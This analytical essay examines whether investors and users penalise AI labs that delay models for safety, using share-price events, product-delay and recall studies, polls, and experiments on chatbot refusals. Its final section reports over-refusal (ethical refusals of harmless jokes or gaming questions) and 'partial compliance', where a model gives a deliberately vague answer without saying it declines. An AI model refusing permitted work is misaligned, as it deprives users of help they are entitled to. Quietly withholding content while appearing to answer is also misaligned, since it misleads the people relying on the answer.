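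AI shares surged the following Monday, 23 November, after the chipmaker Nvidia brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive. Anthropic was falling that afternoon even though the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was up about 4% (Moadel 2026, *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*). The AI rally faded on Tuesday (Choe 2026, *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market*), and Anthropic dropped below $83 for the first time. On Friday, the first session after the Thanksgiving holiday, it gained 11% (EconoTimes 2026, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*), its best day since listing.

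Amodei published his essay the following Monday. He wrote that Anthropic would start pretraining its next generation of models, the long first phase of learning from large amounts of data, in January instead of November. It might wait longer if its security and alignment work had not progressed enough by then. The shares opened about 7% higher, Nolan reported. They closed at $106.45, up 15.9% and their highest close since the listing, according to 정 (2026) in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, a report for the Korean outlet iNews24. The company's market value rose by $190 billion that day, to $1.42 trillion.

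The shares stood at $121.04 on Thursday 3 December after six straight rises, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

| Period | Anthropic | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November | +11.0% | +1.6% | +2.3% |
| 30 November (delay announced) | +15.9% | +0.6% | +1.4% |
| 1 to 3 December | +13.7% | +0.8% | +1.2% |

The general market explains little of the rise on 30 November. If Anthropic's shares tend to move one-for-one with the S&P 500, their abnormal return was about 15.2%. Even if they tend to move three times as much as the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite, it was about 11.5%.

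Anthropic's shares also outperformed the market on the days around the announcement, so Monday's rise is weaker evidence that investors valued the delay. The shares beat the S&P 500 by 9 percentage points on the Friday, before anyone had read the essay, and by another 13 over the three days after the announcement. If investors had decided on Monday that the delay was worth 15% to the company, it would not explain the further 14% rise by Thursday. Something else was probably lifting the shares during the week, and probably on Monday too.

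### Other reasons to buy that day

Buying by index funds is one possible explanation. The index company MSCI had said it would add Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading on 30 November, the same day as the essay. Funds that track those indexes have to buy the shares whatever their managers think of the company, and they tend to do so close to the time of entry. Dina reported that the analytics firm Intropic estimated such funds could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) linked a rise of more than 3% before the market opened on Monday to the index entry and did not mention a delay.

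Trading volume fits this explanation only loosely. Investors traded about 336 million Anthropic shares on the Monday, 2.3 times as many as in the previous session. But that was the shortened session after Thanksgiving, so the comparison exaggerates the increase.

A second possible explanation is news about what Anthropic's models could do. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that the company had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, though Nolan noted that some experts thought the claims overblown. 정 recounts that on Monday Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Shares in security companies jumped, with Cloudflare up 11.9% and Palo Alto Networks up 10.1%. Investors who expected years of new security work may well have concluded that the lab with the code-breaking model was also worth more. If so, they were rewarding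 Anthropic's capability within hours of the delay.

AI shares in general were also rising. CNA's *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks* (2026) described the day as a continuing recovery from the recent sell-off. Alphabet rose 7.4% and the memory-chip maker Micron rose 6.7%, though neither had delayed anything for safety. Alphabet's rise is hard to interpret because its subsidiary Google DeepMind competes with Anthropic and might gain from a six-week pause. Constantin mentions another possible cause, that Google DeepMind had credited a leap in its Gemini models to AI-assisted self-improvement the day before. An analyst who used Alphabet as the benchmark would cut Anthropic's abnormal return roughly in half, but would not know whether this made the estimate more or less accurate.

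Anthropic had closed below its offer price as recently as the Wednesday, and 정 thought that bargain hunters had also contributed to the rise. November had been volatile for all technology shares, and shares that have just fallen sharply in such a market often rebound sharply. The S&P 500 had at one point stood more than 11% below its record high, according to the Associated Press' *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026), and the week before the announcement had been its best since April 2025.

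The essay itself contained news besides the delay. Amodei wrote that the company was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety work, had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and wanted Congress to regulate the whole industry. Investors might have disliked the delay but liked his proposed law, which would slow rivals too.

### What kind of delay it was

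The announcement was also only a mild test of investors' patience. A six-week delay to pretraining would affect customers only by making the finished model arrive later, and many might never know, because Anthropic had given no launch date. An investor who cared only about next year's sales therefore had little reason to mind.

One part of the essay came closer to describing a delay that investors might penalize. Constantin reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and that some launches had slipped as a result. Those launches would have brought in revenue soon. If Anthropic had announced only this pause, on an ordinary day, the share price would be much better evidence of how investors treat a cautious launch.

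People who bought the shares on 19 November also knew that the company was willing to delay its work, because the prospectus had disclosed an earlier training delay and Amodei had been calling for a slower industry since September. Any discount they demanded for this has been in the price since the first trade, so the return on a later announcement day does not measure it.

The timing also reduced the financial risk to Anthropic. A company that expects investors to dislike some news has most to lose by announcing it just before selling shares. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after trading began, when it had already raised the money. Dina also reported that Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had each sold more than $280 million of stock in the offering. The episode is therefore a poor guide to what a lab would do in the weeks before a share sale, when the pressure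 in Stein's model is strongest. None of this is evidence that the Amodeis chose the date to reduce financial risk.

Some investors may still have welcomed the delay for its own sake. 정 reports the view that the safety measures made the company more trustworthy. A lab that can wait may also look like it is ahead. After large Democratic gains in the midterm elections, which the Associated Press said could lead to tougher rules for the industry, investors may have liked a company already used to restraint. The closing price is equally consistent with each of these reasonable explanations.

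### How big a penalty the price could hide

Even if we ignore the contamination and treat everything else that happened on 30 November as ordinary noise, we can't estimate α and β reliably. Anthropic had been trading for only six days, which gives five close-to-close daily returns, and these include a day when the share fell while the market rose sharply.

By a rough calculation, the 15% abnormal return was too small to rule out chance. Suppose the shares typically stray from the market by 8% a day, a guess in line with their first week. With five observations, the usual 5% significance test requires an abnormal return of about 2.8 standard deviations. Uncertainty in the average return raises that threshold by another tenth, to about 24%.

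The same calculation puts the true effect of the news between a loss of about 9% and a gain of about 40%. A 9% loss on Anthropic's value before the announcement would be roughly $110 billion. The launch could therefore still have caused a very large loss that other news happened to offset in the 30 November share price.

If the delay simply pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks, and investors discount those profits at 10% a year, the company would lose a little over 1% of its value. Gan's model gives a higher figure. In the model, a six-week delay cuts a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize from 33% to about 31%, so a share price based entirely on hopes for that prize should fall by about 7%.

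A single day's price change is far too noisy to rule out either figure. With noise of 8% a day, researchers would need about ten such announcements for an 80% chance of detecting a 7% loss, and nearly 400 for the same chance of detecting the loss of just over 1%. With older, less volatile shares, they would need fewer. If the noise were 2% a day, about two dozen announcements would be enough to detect even the smaller loss.

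The rise is evidence against the strong claim that investors reliably sell off shares in any lab that slows down for safety, but it is consistent with either a modest penalty or a modest reward for slowing down.

### The shares of OpenAI's partners

OpenAI has no listed shares, but several of its suppliers and partners do. Oracle and CoreWeave rent out computing power, and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Broadcom make chips. When OpenAI held back models in August and September 2026, investors who thought this would damage its business could have sold shares in those companies.

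These shares do react to news about OpenAI. On 4 December 2026, the media reported that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. The reports attributed this to a muted response to its latest model, GPT-6.2. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest price in more than three years, and AMD, Broadcom and CoreWeave also fell sharply, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Even here the cause is uncertain, because Nvidia fell 7.8% that day after a report that it would miss a deadline for filing its accounts, which could have lowered share prices across the sector.

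But the news on 4 December was about weak sales, and a safety hold affects a supplier differently. A lab that spends another month testing a finished model still pays for its data centres, and may need more computing power for the tests. Suppliers would lose only if investors came to doubt that OpenAI could pay its bills in later years. Any effect on a partner's shares would also be diluted, because OpenAI accounts for only part of the partner's value. If a fifth of a supplier's value comes from OpenAI, and a hold makes OpenAI's business worth 5% less, the supplier should lose about 1% of its value, which is an ordinary day's movement for a technology share.

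An analyst could still look for an effect by pooling the partners' share-price changes on the days when each hold became public and comparing them with those of similar companies that do little business with OpenAI. Without that comparison, the partners' share prices are not evidence for or against a penalty.

### Delays for poor performance

Two delays from 2025 show how investors respond when a product is late because it doesn't work well enough. On Friday 7 March 2025, Apple said that its more personalised Siri voice assistant would take longer than planned. On 15 May, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth, its largest AI model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough.

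Meta's shares fell 2.4% that day while the S&P 500 rose 0.4%. The bad news was about Meta's ability to build a strong model, so the fall was not a launch penalty.

Apple's shares fell 4.9% on the Monday after its statement on Siri, during a wider sell-off over tariffs and the economy. The S&P 500 fell 2.7% that day and the Nasdaq Composite 4%. Apple fell less than one percentage point more than the Nasdaq, so treating the full 4.9% as a reaction to the Siri news would be misleading. Apple's shares had also risen on the Friday, when the news came out.

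If investors mistake a safety delay for a performance delay, the company's shares might fall as much as Meta's did. Investors will also be less likely to believe a careful lab's explanation if struggling labs often give the same one.

### Releases that went wrong

Alphabet's best-known share price falls over AI came after it had already shown or released a product. In February 2023, Google unveiled Bard, a chatbot to rival OpenAI's newly popular ChatGPT. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope. When the error came to light on 8 February, Alphabet's shares fell 7.7%, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. The S&P 500 fell 1.1% that day. Microsoft had presented its new AI-powered Bing search engine the day before, so some of the loss probably reflected fear of competition.

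A year later, Google's Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, and on 22 February 2024 the company paused the feature. The shares edged up that day but fell 4.4% the following Monday, after days of public criticism, while the wider market barely moved. A study of the pause date alone would therefore have found no penalty, while a longer window would have included a fall that might be attributed to the pause. The fall was more likely a reaction to the faulty release and the controversy that followed.

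| Event | Company's shares | S&P 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard's error, 8 February 2023 | −7.7% | −1.1% | −6.6 points |
| Monday after the Gemini pause, 26 February 2024 | −4.4% | −0.4% | −4.0 points |
| Monday after Apple's Siri statement, 10 March 2025 | −4.9% | −2.7% | −2.2 points |
| Report of Behemoth's delay, 15 May 2025 | −2.4% | +0.4% | −2.8 points |

The two largest differences followed releases that went wrong, which gave Alphabet a reason to check its products more carefully. But four famous cases are weak evidence. People remember the Bard error because the shares fell so far, and nobody keeps a list of flawed AI products that didn't affect share prices.

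### When a rival releases a model

Investors may not know how much a delay matters until a competitor takes advantage of it, so a delayed lab may lose value on a day when it announces nothing. A study that looks only at the share price around the lab's own announcement would then miss most of the loss.

One company's AI release can sharply move other companies' share prices. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to the best American ones at what seemed a much lower cost. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, a loss of almost $600 billion in market value, while the S&P 500 fell 1.5%. Investors seem to have feared that labs would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. Apple and Meta, which stood to benefit from cheaper AI, rose the same day.

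The week between R1's public release and the fall in share prices is a problem for event studies, because the result depends on whether the analyst dates the event to the model's publication or to the moment when investors understood it. The direction of the effect also differed between companies, which an average across the technology sector would have hidden.

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, examined an earlier release with a much larger sample. They ranked publicly traded American companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could affect, then compared the share returns of the most and least exposed after ChatGPT came out. The most exposed companies' shares returned about 0.4 percentage points more per day than those of the least exposed. The result shows that investors reprice many companies when a strong model appears. It doesn't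 show what a competing lab loses by being late, because most companies in the sample use AI rather than develop it.

Neither of these cases isolates the effect of a safety delay on share prices, and no published event study appears to have done so. The ideal study would compare safety delays with performance delays of similar length at the same labs, where outsiders had checked the reason for each delay. Few labs have had their own publicly traded shares for long enough to make this possible.

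If Anthropic extends the pause in January, it will provide a second observation. Analysts will then have about 30 more trading days from which to estimate an expected return, and the MSCI index entry will be long past. They will still have to allow for other disturbances in that period. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, which will force another group of funds to buy its shares, and EconoTimes reported that up to 303 million restricted securities may become eligible for sale on 15 December.

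## Delays and recalls in other industries

A loss of about 9% could have gone undetected in Anthropic's share price on 30 November. Researchers who study older industries can average over hundreds of late products and recalls, so they can detect much smaller losses. But most of the delays they studied probably had little to do with safety, which limits what we can learn about AI labs from the averages.

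### Late products

In *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 companies that announced between 1984 and 1991 that a new product would miss its promised date. They measured abnormal returns over the day of the announcement and the day before. The average company lost 5.25% of its market value, or $119 million in 1991 dollars. Companies in highly competitive industries lost more, while large and diversified companies lost less.

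*Intra-Industry Effects of Delayed New Product Introductions* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2007) examined 324 delays that the *Wall Street Journal* reported between 1989 and 1997. Share prices fell by an average of 11.4%, but the median fall was only 4.1%. A few very large losses raised the average, so the median is a better guide to an ordinary delay. About one in five companies saw no fall in their share price.

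Waiting alone can't explain a loss of 4%. Only 73 of the 324 announcements included an estimate of the delay, and the median estimate was three months. At a discount rate of 10% a year, pushing back all of a company's profits by three months would cut its value by about 2.4%. Most of these companies sold other products too, so the cost of waiting was usually lower. The rest of the loss presumably came from customers who would buy elsewhere and from what investors learned about the company from the delay.

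Investors often learned from a delay that the company was badly run. Hendricks and Singhal studied more than 450 companies with product delays between 1987 and 2003, and Georgia Tech's *Profits Crash When Firms Delay Product Launches* lists poor management, weak coordination between departments and resource shortages among the causes. Shareholder value fell by about 12% on average. Profitability also fell. *The Effect of Product Introduction Delays on Operating Performance* reports a median decline in return on assets of roughly 3% over the three years around the announcement. Hendricks and Singhal conclude that investors were right to sell. But a badly run company would probably have earned less even without a delay, so the delay may not have caused the whole decline in profit.

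If investors believe that a lab delayed a model for safety, the lab should avoid the part of the loss that reflects bad management. It should also lose less if, like Anthropic, it had not promised a release date. An estimated loss of 4% or 5% is therefore probably too high for a short safety delay at a typical company. But AI labs are not typical, because a few weeks can matter more to them than a few months did to a computer maker in 1990.

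### Recalling a product before anyone complains

Like a company that launches a product cautiously, one that recalls a product before anyone forces it to is taking more care than it has to, though it does so after the sale. Investors can punish it for that. Researchers call a recall proactive if the company found the defect itself and acted before consumers reported an incident or a regulator stepped in, and passive otherwise.

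Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) compared proactive and passive recalls of American consumer products between 1996 and 2007. *The financial impact of product recall announcements in China* (Zhao, Li and Flynn, 2013) reports the 2009 study's results for 24 proactive recalls and 65 passive ones. Shares fell 0.6% on the day of a proactive recall and rose 0.4% on the day of a passive one, though the rise could easily be chance.

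Chen, Ganesan and Liu argue that investors read early action as a sign of serious trouble. A recall is expensive, so a company that volunteers for one presumably expects something worse if it waits. Timing could also explain the difference. By the time a company makes a passive recall, customers may have complained for weeks and the shares may already have fallen. A study of the announcement day would miss that earlier loss and make the passive company look better off than it is.

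Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in China. They studied 42 recalls between 2002 and early 2011 and found that, relative to the share's usual daily movements, the fall in share price after passive recalls was about two and a half times as large as after proactive ones. They suggest that Chinese investors saw proactive companies as more responsible and their defects as minor. However, every proactive recall in the sample came from a car maker, while the passive group included a dairy company that had sold milk tainted with melamine, an industrial chemical that can kill. The difference between the products may therefore explain more of the gap than acting early does.

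The largest of these comparisons, *Product recalls* (Bernon, Bastl and colleagues, 2018), is inconclusive. It covers 296 recalls worldwide between 2005 and 2014. Companies lost 1.1% on average after a proactive recall and 2.5% after a passive one, but returns varied so much that chance could explain the difference. The danger of the product mattered far more. Companies lost 6.7% when the defect could kill or severely injure someone, and 0.5% when it was unlikely to hurt anyone.

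| Researchers | Sample | Window | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendricks and Singhal | 101 product delays, 1984–1991 | 2 days | −5.25% |
| Chen and colleagues | 324 product delays, 1989–1997 | 2 days | −11.4% (median −4.1%) |
| Chen, Ganesan and Liu | 89 US consumer recalls, 1996–2007 | 1 day | −0.6% proactive, +0.4% passive |
| Zhao and colleagues | 42 Chinese recalls, 2002–2011 | 2 days | −2.5% |
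| Bernon and colleagues | 296 recalls, 2005–2014 | 3 days | −1.1% proactive, −2.5% passive |

A few days may also be too short to measure how a recall affects a company's value. Liu, Shankar and Yun (2017), in *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls*, followed companies for longer after 280 car recalls between 2005 and 2015. According to MSI's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, starting the recall voluntarily was among the responses that helped a company's long-term value most. Sikdar (2024), in *From Product Recalls to Recovery*, pooled earlier studies and found that shares typically fall after voluntary recalls, by amounts that vary with national culture. Acting early does seem to cost a company something in the first few days. It is unclear whether it costs more than waiting to be forced, though the larger and later studies tend to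 suggest it doesn't.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

Car makers seem to behave as if being the first to announce a recall would hurt them. In *Hiding in the Herd*, Ujjal Mukherjee, Kaitlin Wowak and three colleagues analysed 3,117 American car recalls between 1966 and 2013. They used a statistical model in which each recall can temporarily raise the chance of another, and found that 73% of recalls came in clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall and lasted 34 days, with seven or eight recalls following the first.

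The share price of the first company to announce a recall in a cluster fell by up to 67% more than those of the companies that followed. If a later recall cut a company's value by 0.6%, for example, the first would cut it by as much as 1%. The first company's loss was also larger when more time had passed since the previous recall, and followers lost least if they announced soon after the leader. A company that has found a defect therefore has a reason to delay its recall until a competitor announces one.

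The recall research is closer to evidence for the response link than anything in the delay studies, because the suspected response is a delay in removing dangerous cars from the road. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021) quotes the researchers on two cases, Toyota's unintended acceleration and General Motors' faulty ignition switches, which they associate with 37 and 124 deaths respectively. Both companies hesitated after they knew of the defect.

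Recalls can cluster for innocent reasons too. Car makers share suppliers, and when Takata's airbags proved defective, more than 20 manufacturers had to recall cars. To tell hiding from coincidence, an outsider would need to know when each company first learned of its defect. Wowak told Roddel that the American car-safety regulator did not require companies to report that date, but the drug regulator did.

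Customers may respond better than investors to the company that recalls first. Kumar, Steven and Guntuka (2025), in *Recall Campaign Timing*, examined car recalls between 2010 and 2015. Companies benefited from waiting for competitors to recall first, with diminishing returns, but starting first had sales advantages. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024), reviewing research on recalls, cite work suggesting that managers suppress voluntary recalls for fear of looking incompetent and hurting their job prospects.

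Financial executives admit to a similar trade-off. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 of them in late 2003 and found that 78% would sacrifice long-term value to keep earnings smooth. The 78% refers only to smoothing, but people often quote it as the share who would sacrifice value to meet an earnings target. Duke's Fuqua School of Business encouraged this by announcing the results as *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value to Meet Earnings Expectations*. The survey also found that companies would give up value to hit a short-term target, according to a 2004 draft of the paper.

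The executives preferred cutting actual spending to using accounting tricks, even legal ones. This supports Stein's assumption that managers will quietly trade future value for current earnings. But the survey was not about safety, and the executives faced no consequences for their answers. An executive who would postpone maintenance might still refuse to skip a test that could prevent deaths.

### Waymo and Cruise

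In August 2023 California allowed two companies to charge for driverless taxi rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, began as a Google project in 2009 and was expanding slowly. Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, was entering many new cities and aimed for $1 billion in revenue by 2025. Within days of the decision, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's motor vehicle department asked the company to halve its fleet in the city.

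On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff.

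Cruise later agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. The press put its settlement with the pedestrian at between $8 million and $12 million. These sums were trivial compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into the company, and losing permission to operate did far more damage. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, when Waymo was providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week.

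Two companies and one accident aren't enough to show that caution was rewarded. A human driver caused the first collision, and Cruise might have kept its permits if it had been franker about the second. General Motors also cited the cost of expansion and growing competition when it left the robotaxi business. Investors' reaction to California's suspension of the permits is hard to judge from General Motors' share price, because the company withdrew its profit forecast the same day over a strike.

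Waymo's slower pace also hurt its valuation. In 2019 Morgan Stanley analysts cut their estimate of the company's value from $175 billion to $105 billion, partly because the industry was taking longer than they expected to remove safety drivers. Alphabet could afford to wait, but a smaller company with the same engineering standards might have run out of money before Cruise had its accident.

### Why drug makers don't skip trials

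A week of delay is expensive for a drug maker. Bernon and colleagues estimate that research takes 10 to 15 years before a launch, and a late drug has less time on the market before its patent expires. Doctors may also start prescribing something else. Drug makers still test their products despite this pressure, which suggests that competition alone isn't enough to make companies abandon testing.

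A company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug in the United States. The main trials are a legal minimum rather than an extra safety margin that a company could choose to cut. Companies still race to recruit patients and file their applications, but none can win the market by skipping these trials.

Shared rules also change how a delay affects rivals, as two cases in Chen and colleagues' paper illustrate. In 1995 the chipmaker AMD said its K5 processor would be late, and shares in its competitor Intel rose about 3%. In 1992 the FDA told Centocor that it lacked enough data to approve Centoxin, a drug for septic shock. Centocor's shares fell 41% in a day, and shares in three competitors also fell. Investors may have concluded that the FDA would hold those companies to the same standard.

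Centocor then had to run another trial, which it stopped in January 1993 after an early analysis raised concern about extra deaths among patients without the type of infection the drug targeted. The delay had cost shareholders a great deal, but it had kept a possibly harmful drug off the American market. Without a rule against it, a company facing a 41% loss would have had a strong reason to sell the drug before testing it further.

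Liability gives drug makers another reason to test. Merck's legal costs after it withdrew the painkiller Vioxx exceeded $7.7 billion, according to a news report that Bernon and colleagues cite. In their sample, drug companies lost an average of 4.6% of their stock market value after a recall, and car companies lost 0.8%. One-third of the drug recalls involved a risk of death or serious harm, compared with fewer than 3% of the car recalls. A drug maker that skimps on testing can expect to pay for much of the damage through legal costs and a lower share price.

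### Which lessons apply to AI

AI labs compete more like AMD and Intel than like drug makers. Chen and colleagues found that rivals gained more from a company's delay in competitive, fast-growing industries, where new customers can easily buy from someone else. No regulator makes every lab run the same trial before release, so investors have little reason to expect one lab's delay to spread to the others. This part of the evidence suggests the penalty for delaying a launch could be larger for an AI lab than for the average company.

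Investors may react differently to a withheld AI model than to a product recall. A car maker is unlikely to impress investors by finding a dangerous fuel tank, but a lab that withholds a dangerous model also shows that the model is powerful. We therefore can't use the recall studies to predict even whether share prices would rise or fall on such news. The studies are more relevant when a lab finds a plain defect, such as a model that deletes customers' files.

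A lab can also respond to a problem more cheaply than a car maker. It can change a filter on its own servers overnight, while a car maker has to pay to repair thousands of vehicles. Some of the fall in share prices after a recall reflects that cost. The lab loses this advantage if it has published the model's weights, because it can't retrieve the copies.

Defects in AI are often harder to see. Zhao and colleagues point out that car manufacturers can use identification numbers to find the cars with a faulty part, whereas Chinese dairies mixed milk from many small farms and could not trace the bad batches. They think this helps explain why car makers recalled products early and food companies did not. If someone uses a chatbot to plan an attack, investigators may never learn which model helped, or whether it made any difference. This makes a careless lab less likely to suffer a loss like Cruise's.

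Bad brakes and harmful pills injure people who bought the product, so news of the defect hurts sales directly. Many victims of a misused AI model would not be customers. The person injured by a Cruise robotaxi wasn't a customer either, but the company still lost its business, mainly because California could revoke its permits.

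## What users say they want and what they choose

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. If they chose products on that basis, a lab that slowed down for safety would gain customers. But they use AI more than they did a year ago, and in experiments people rate its refusals very low.

### What pollsters ask

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% called the pace about right and 8% too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

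Other pollsters got similar answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure. YouGov (2026) found that 71% said "too fast" in early May, and that majorities in both parties and every age group still said so a few weeks later.

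Support for caution is weaker when the question mentions a drawback. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove the technology safe. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether they worried more about light regulation of AI companies or about strict regulation that might let a country like China take the lead. Light regulation was the greater worry for 43% and strict regulation for 33%, while 23% were unsure. The two questions differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure how much the mention of China mattered.

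Even in that question, the downside fell on the country. None of these pollsters asked whether people would wait two months for a better chatbot, or put up with a stricter one. Someone who wants the whole industry to slow down has little reason to switch to the slowest lab alone, because one customer barely affects the pace and would bear all the inconvenience. Customers therefore face much the same collective action problem as the labs, and can sincerely want a slowdown while buying from the fastest lab.

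Polls of all adults also include people who never buy AI products. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. If the share was still 38% in September 2026 and all of those non-users thought AI was moving too fast, the overall figure of 64% would require only 42% of users to agree. The true figure for users is probably higher, but a lab can't infer what its customers think from the overall figure.

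Worry has not stopped people from using AI. In June 2026, 52% of the 3,488 adults surveyed by Pew Research Center (2026) were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, about the same share as a year earlier. Roughly a quarter of adults use chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year, even as young people kept adopting it.

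### What users would pay for

Economists can get closer to real purchases with a choice experiment. They show people versions of a product that differ in price and features, then use their choices to estimate how much they value each feature. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, ran one with users of AI assistants. The users would pay the most, $11.20 a month, to keep other people from seeing their conversations, and would pay more when the task was sensitive.

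That result measures how much people value privacy, which some safety measures would reduce. A lab that has staff read flagged chats to catch misuse, for example, takes away what Zou's participants valued most. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on longer testing or a later launch. Refusals are easier to study because users notice them immediately.

### Refusals in blind votes

On the website Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these contests, each with a single request. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to label the rest. The classifier, which was 88% accurate on a test set, separated ethical refusals, in which the model declined because a request seemed harmful or improper,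 from technical ones, in which the model lacked something it needed, such as live data. It also identified answers that included a disclaimer.

| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

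Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against normal answers, and technical refusals won 13%. After adjusting for the models involved and for the length and relevance of the answers, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal cut a model's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for a technical refusal. Neither kind gives users what they asked for, so the difference suggests that users also resent being judged. The difference could also partly reflect which requests get each kind of refusal. When a user asks for today's gold price, for example, the rival model's answer may be an obvious guess, which makes an honest "I don't know" look better.

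Responses with disclaimers did surprisingly well, winning 38% of the time, but that figure is inflated because they often competed against refusals. Against normal answers, responses with an ethical disclaimer won 27% of the time.

Users were only a little more forgiving when a refusal seemed justified. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects harmful text, flagged 30% of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds. Users chose the refusal over the competing response for 11% of the flagged requests and 7% of the unflagged ones. The unflagged requests included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The tool surely misses some dangerous requests, but many of the unflagged ones were probably refused by mistake.

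Arena's voters choose to take part, and some are testing what a model will do. A user can also vote against a refusal without cancelling a subscription, so the 37 points measure annoyance more than lost business.

### The refusals people mind least

How a model declines makes a large difference. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 Americans to rate eight answers each. Before each one, participants read a request and a motive to imagine. They might ask for classic jokes, for example, either to fill a coffee-table book or to rework them into something offensive. The researchers had prepared five kinds of answer:

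- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that offered a safer, related topic
- partial compliance, a general answer with the usable details left out
- a full answer

Participants liked the full answer best, whether their imagined motive was innocent or malicious. They liked the flat refusal least, and rated it especially low for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the model again. Partial compliance lowered positive ratings less than half as much as the flat refusal did. Responses that gave a reason or an alternative fell in between.

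Pasch's data support the same conclusion. Among ethical refusals, those one standard deviation longer than average won 9 percentage points more often, perhaps because they contained reasons or alternatives.

But partial compliance works partly by hiding the refusal. Zheng and colleagues define it as a deliberately vague answer that never says the model is declining. People who rate an answer on the spot may not notice what is missing, while someone who relies on it at work could find out later and be angrier than if the model had refused openly. The experiment used one prepared answer per request, so it could not detect this delayed reaction. The participants were also only pretending to want the answer.

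Zheng and colleagues tested nine models and found partial compliance less common than the other kinds of refusal. They also examined reward models, which grade a model's answers during training, and found that these often ranked partial compliance last. Some gave flat refusals the highest scores when the user's motive was malicious. Training on such grades would push a model towards the kind of caution users dislike most, so reward models, as well as commercial pressure, can affect how often models refuse.

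Newer models may have moved towards the softer approach. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that nine of 18 leading models hedged but still helped with dual-use requests, whose answers could be put to harmless or dangerous use. A count of refusals does not capture this. If a lab's refusal rate falls because its model now hedges, outsiders need to read the answers to know whether the model withholds the dangerous part or merely adds a warning.

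Explanations also help less when refusals are common. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions with prepared answers. Some answers were correct, some were false, and none, two or four, depending on the group, said that the system could not answer. With two of these refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance.

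People in every group that saw refusals were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Refusals also didn't make a system's other answers seem more reliable. Average satisfaction was 3.21 in the group that saw two explained refusals and 3.38 among people who saw none. Almost all of that gap comes from the low scores of the two refusals themselves, so refusing had little effect on satisfaction with the other answers. These refusals were about missing or conflicting information, and people might react differently to a refusal that protects someone else.

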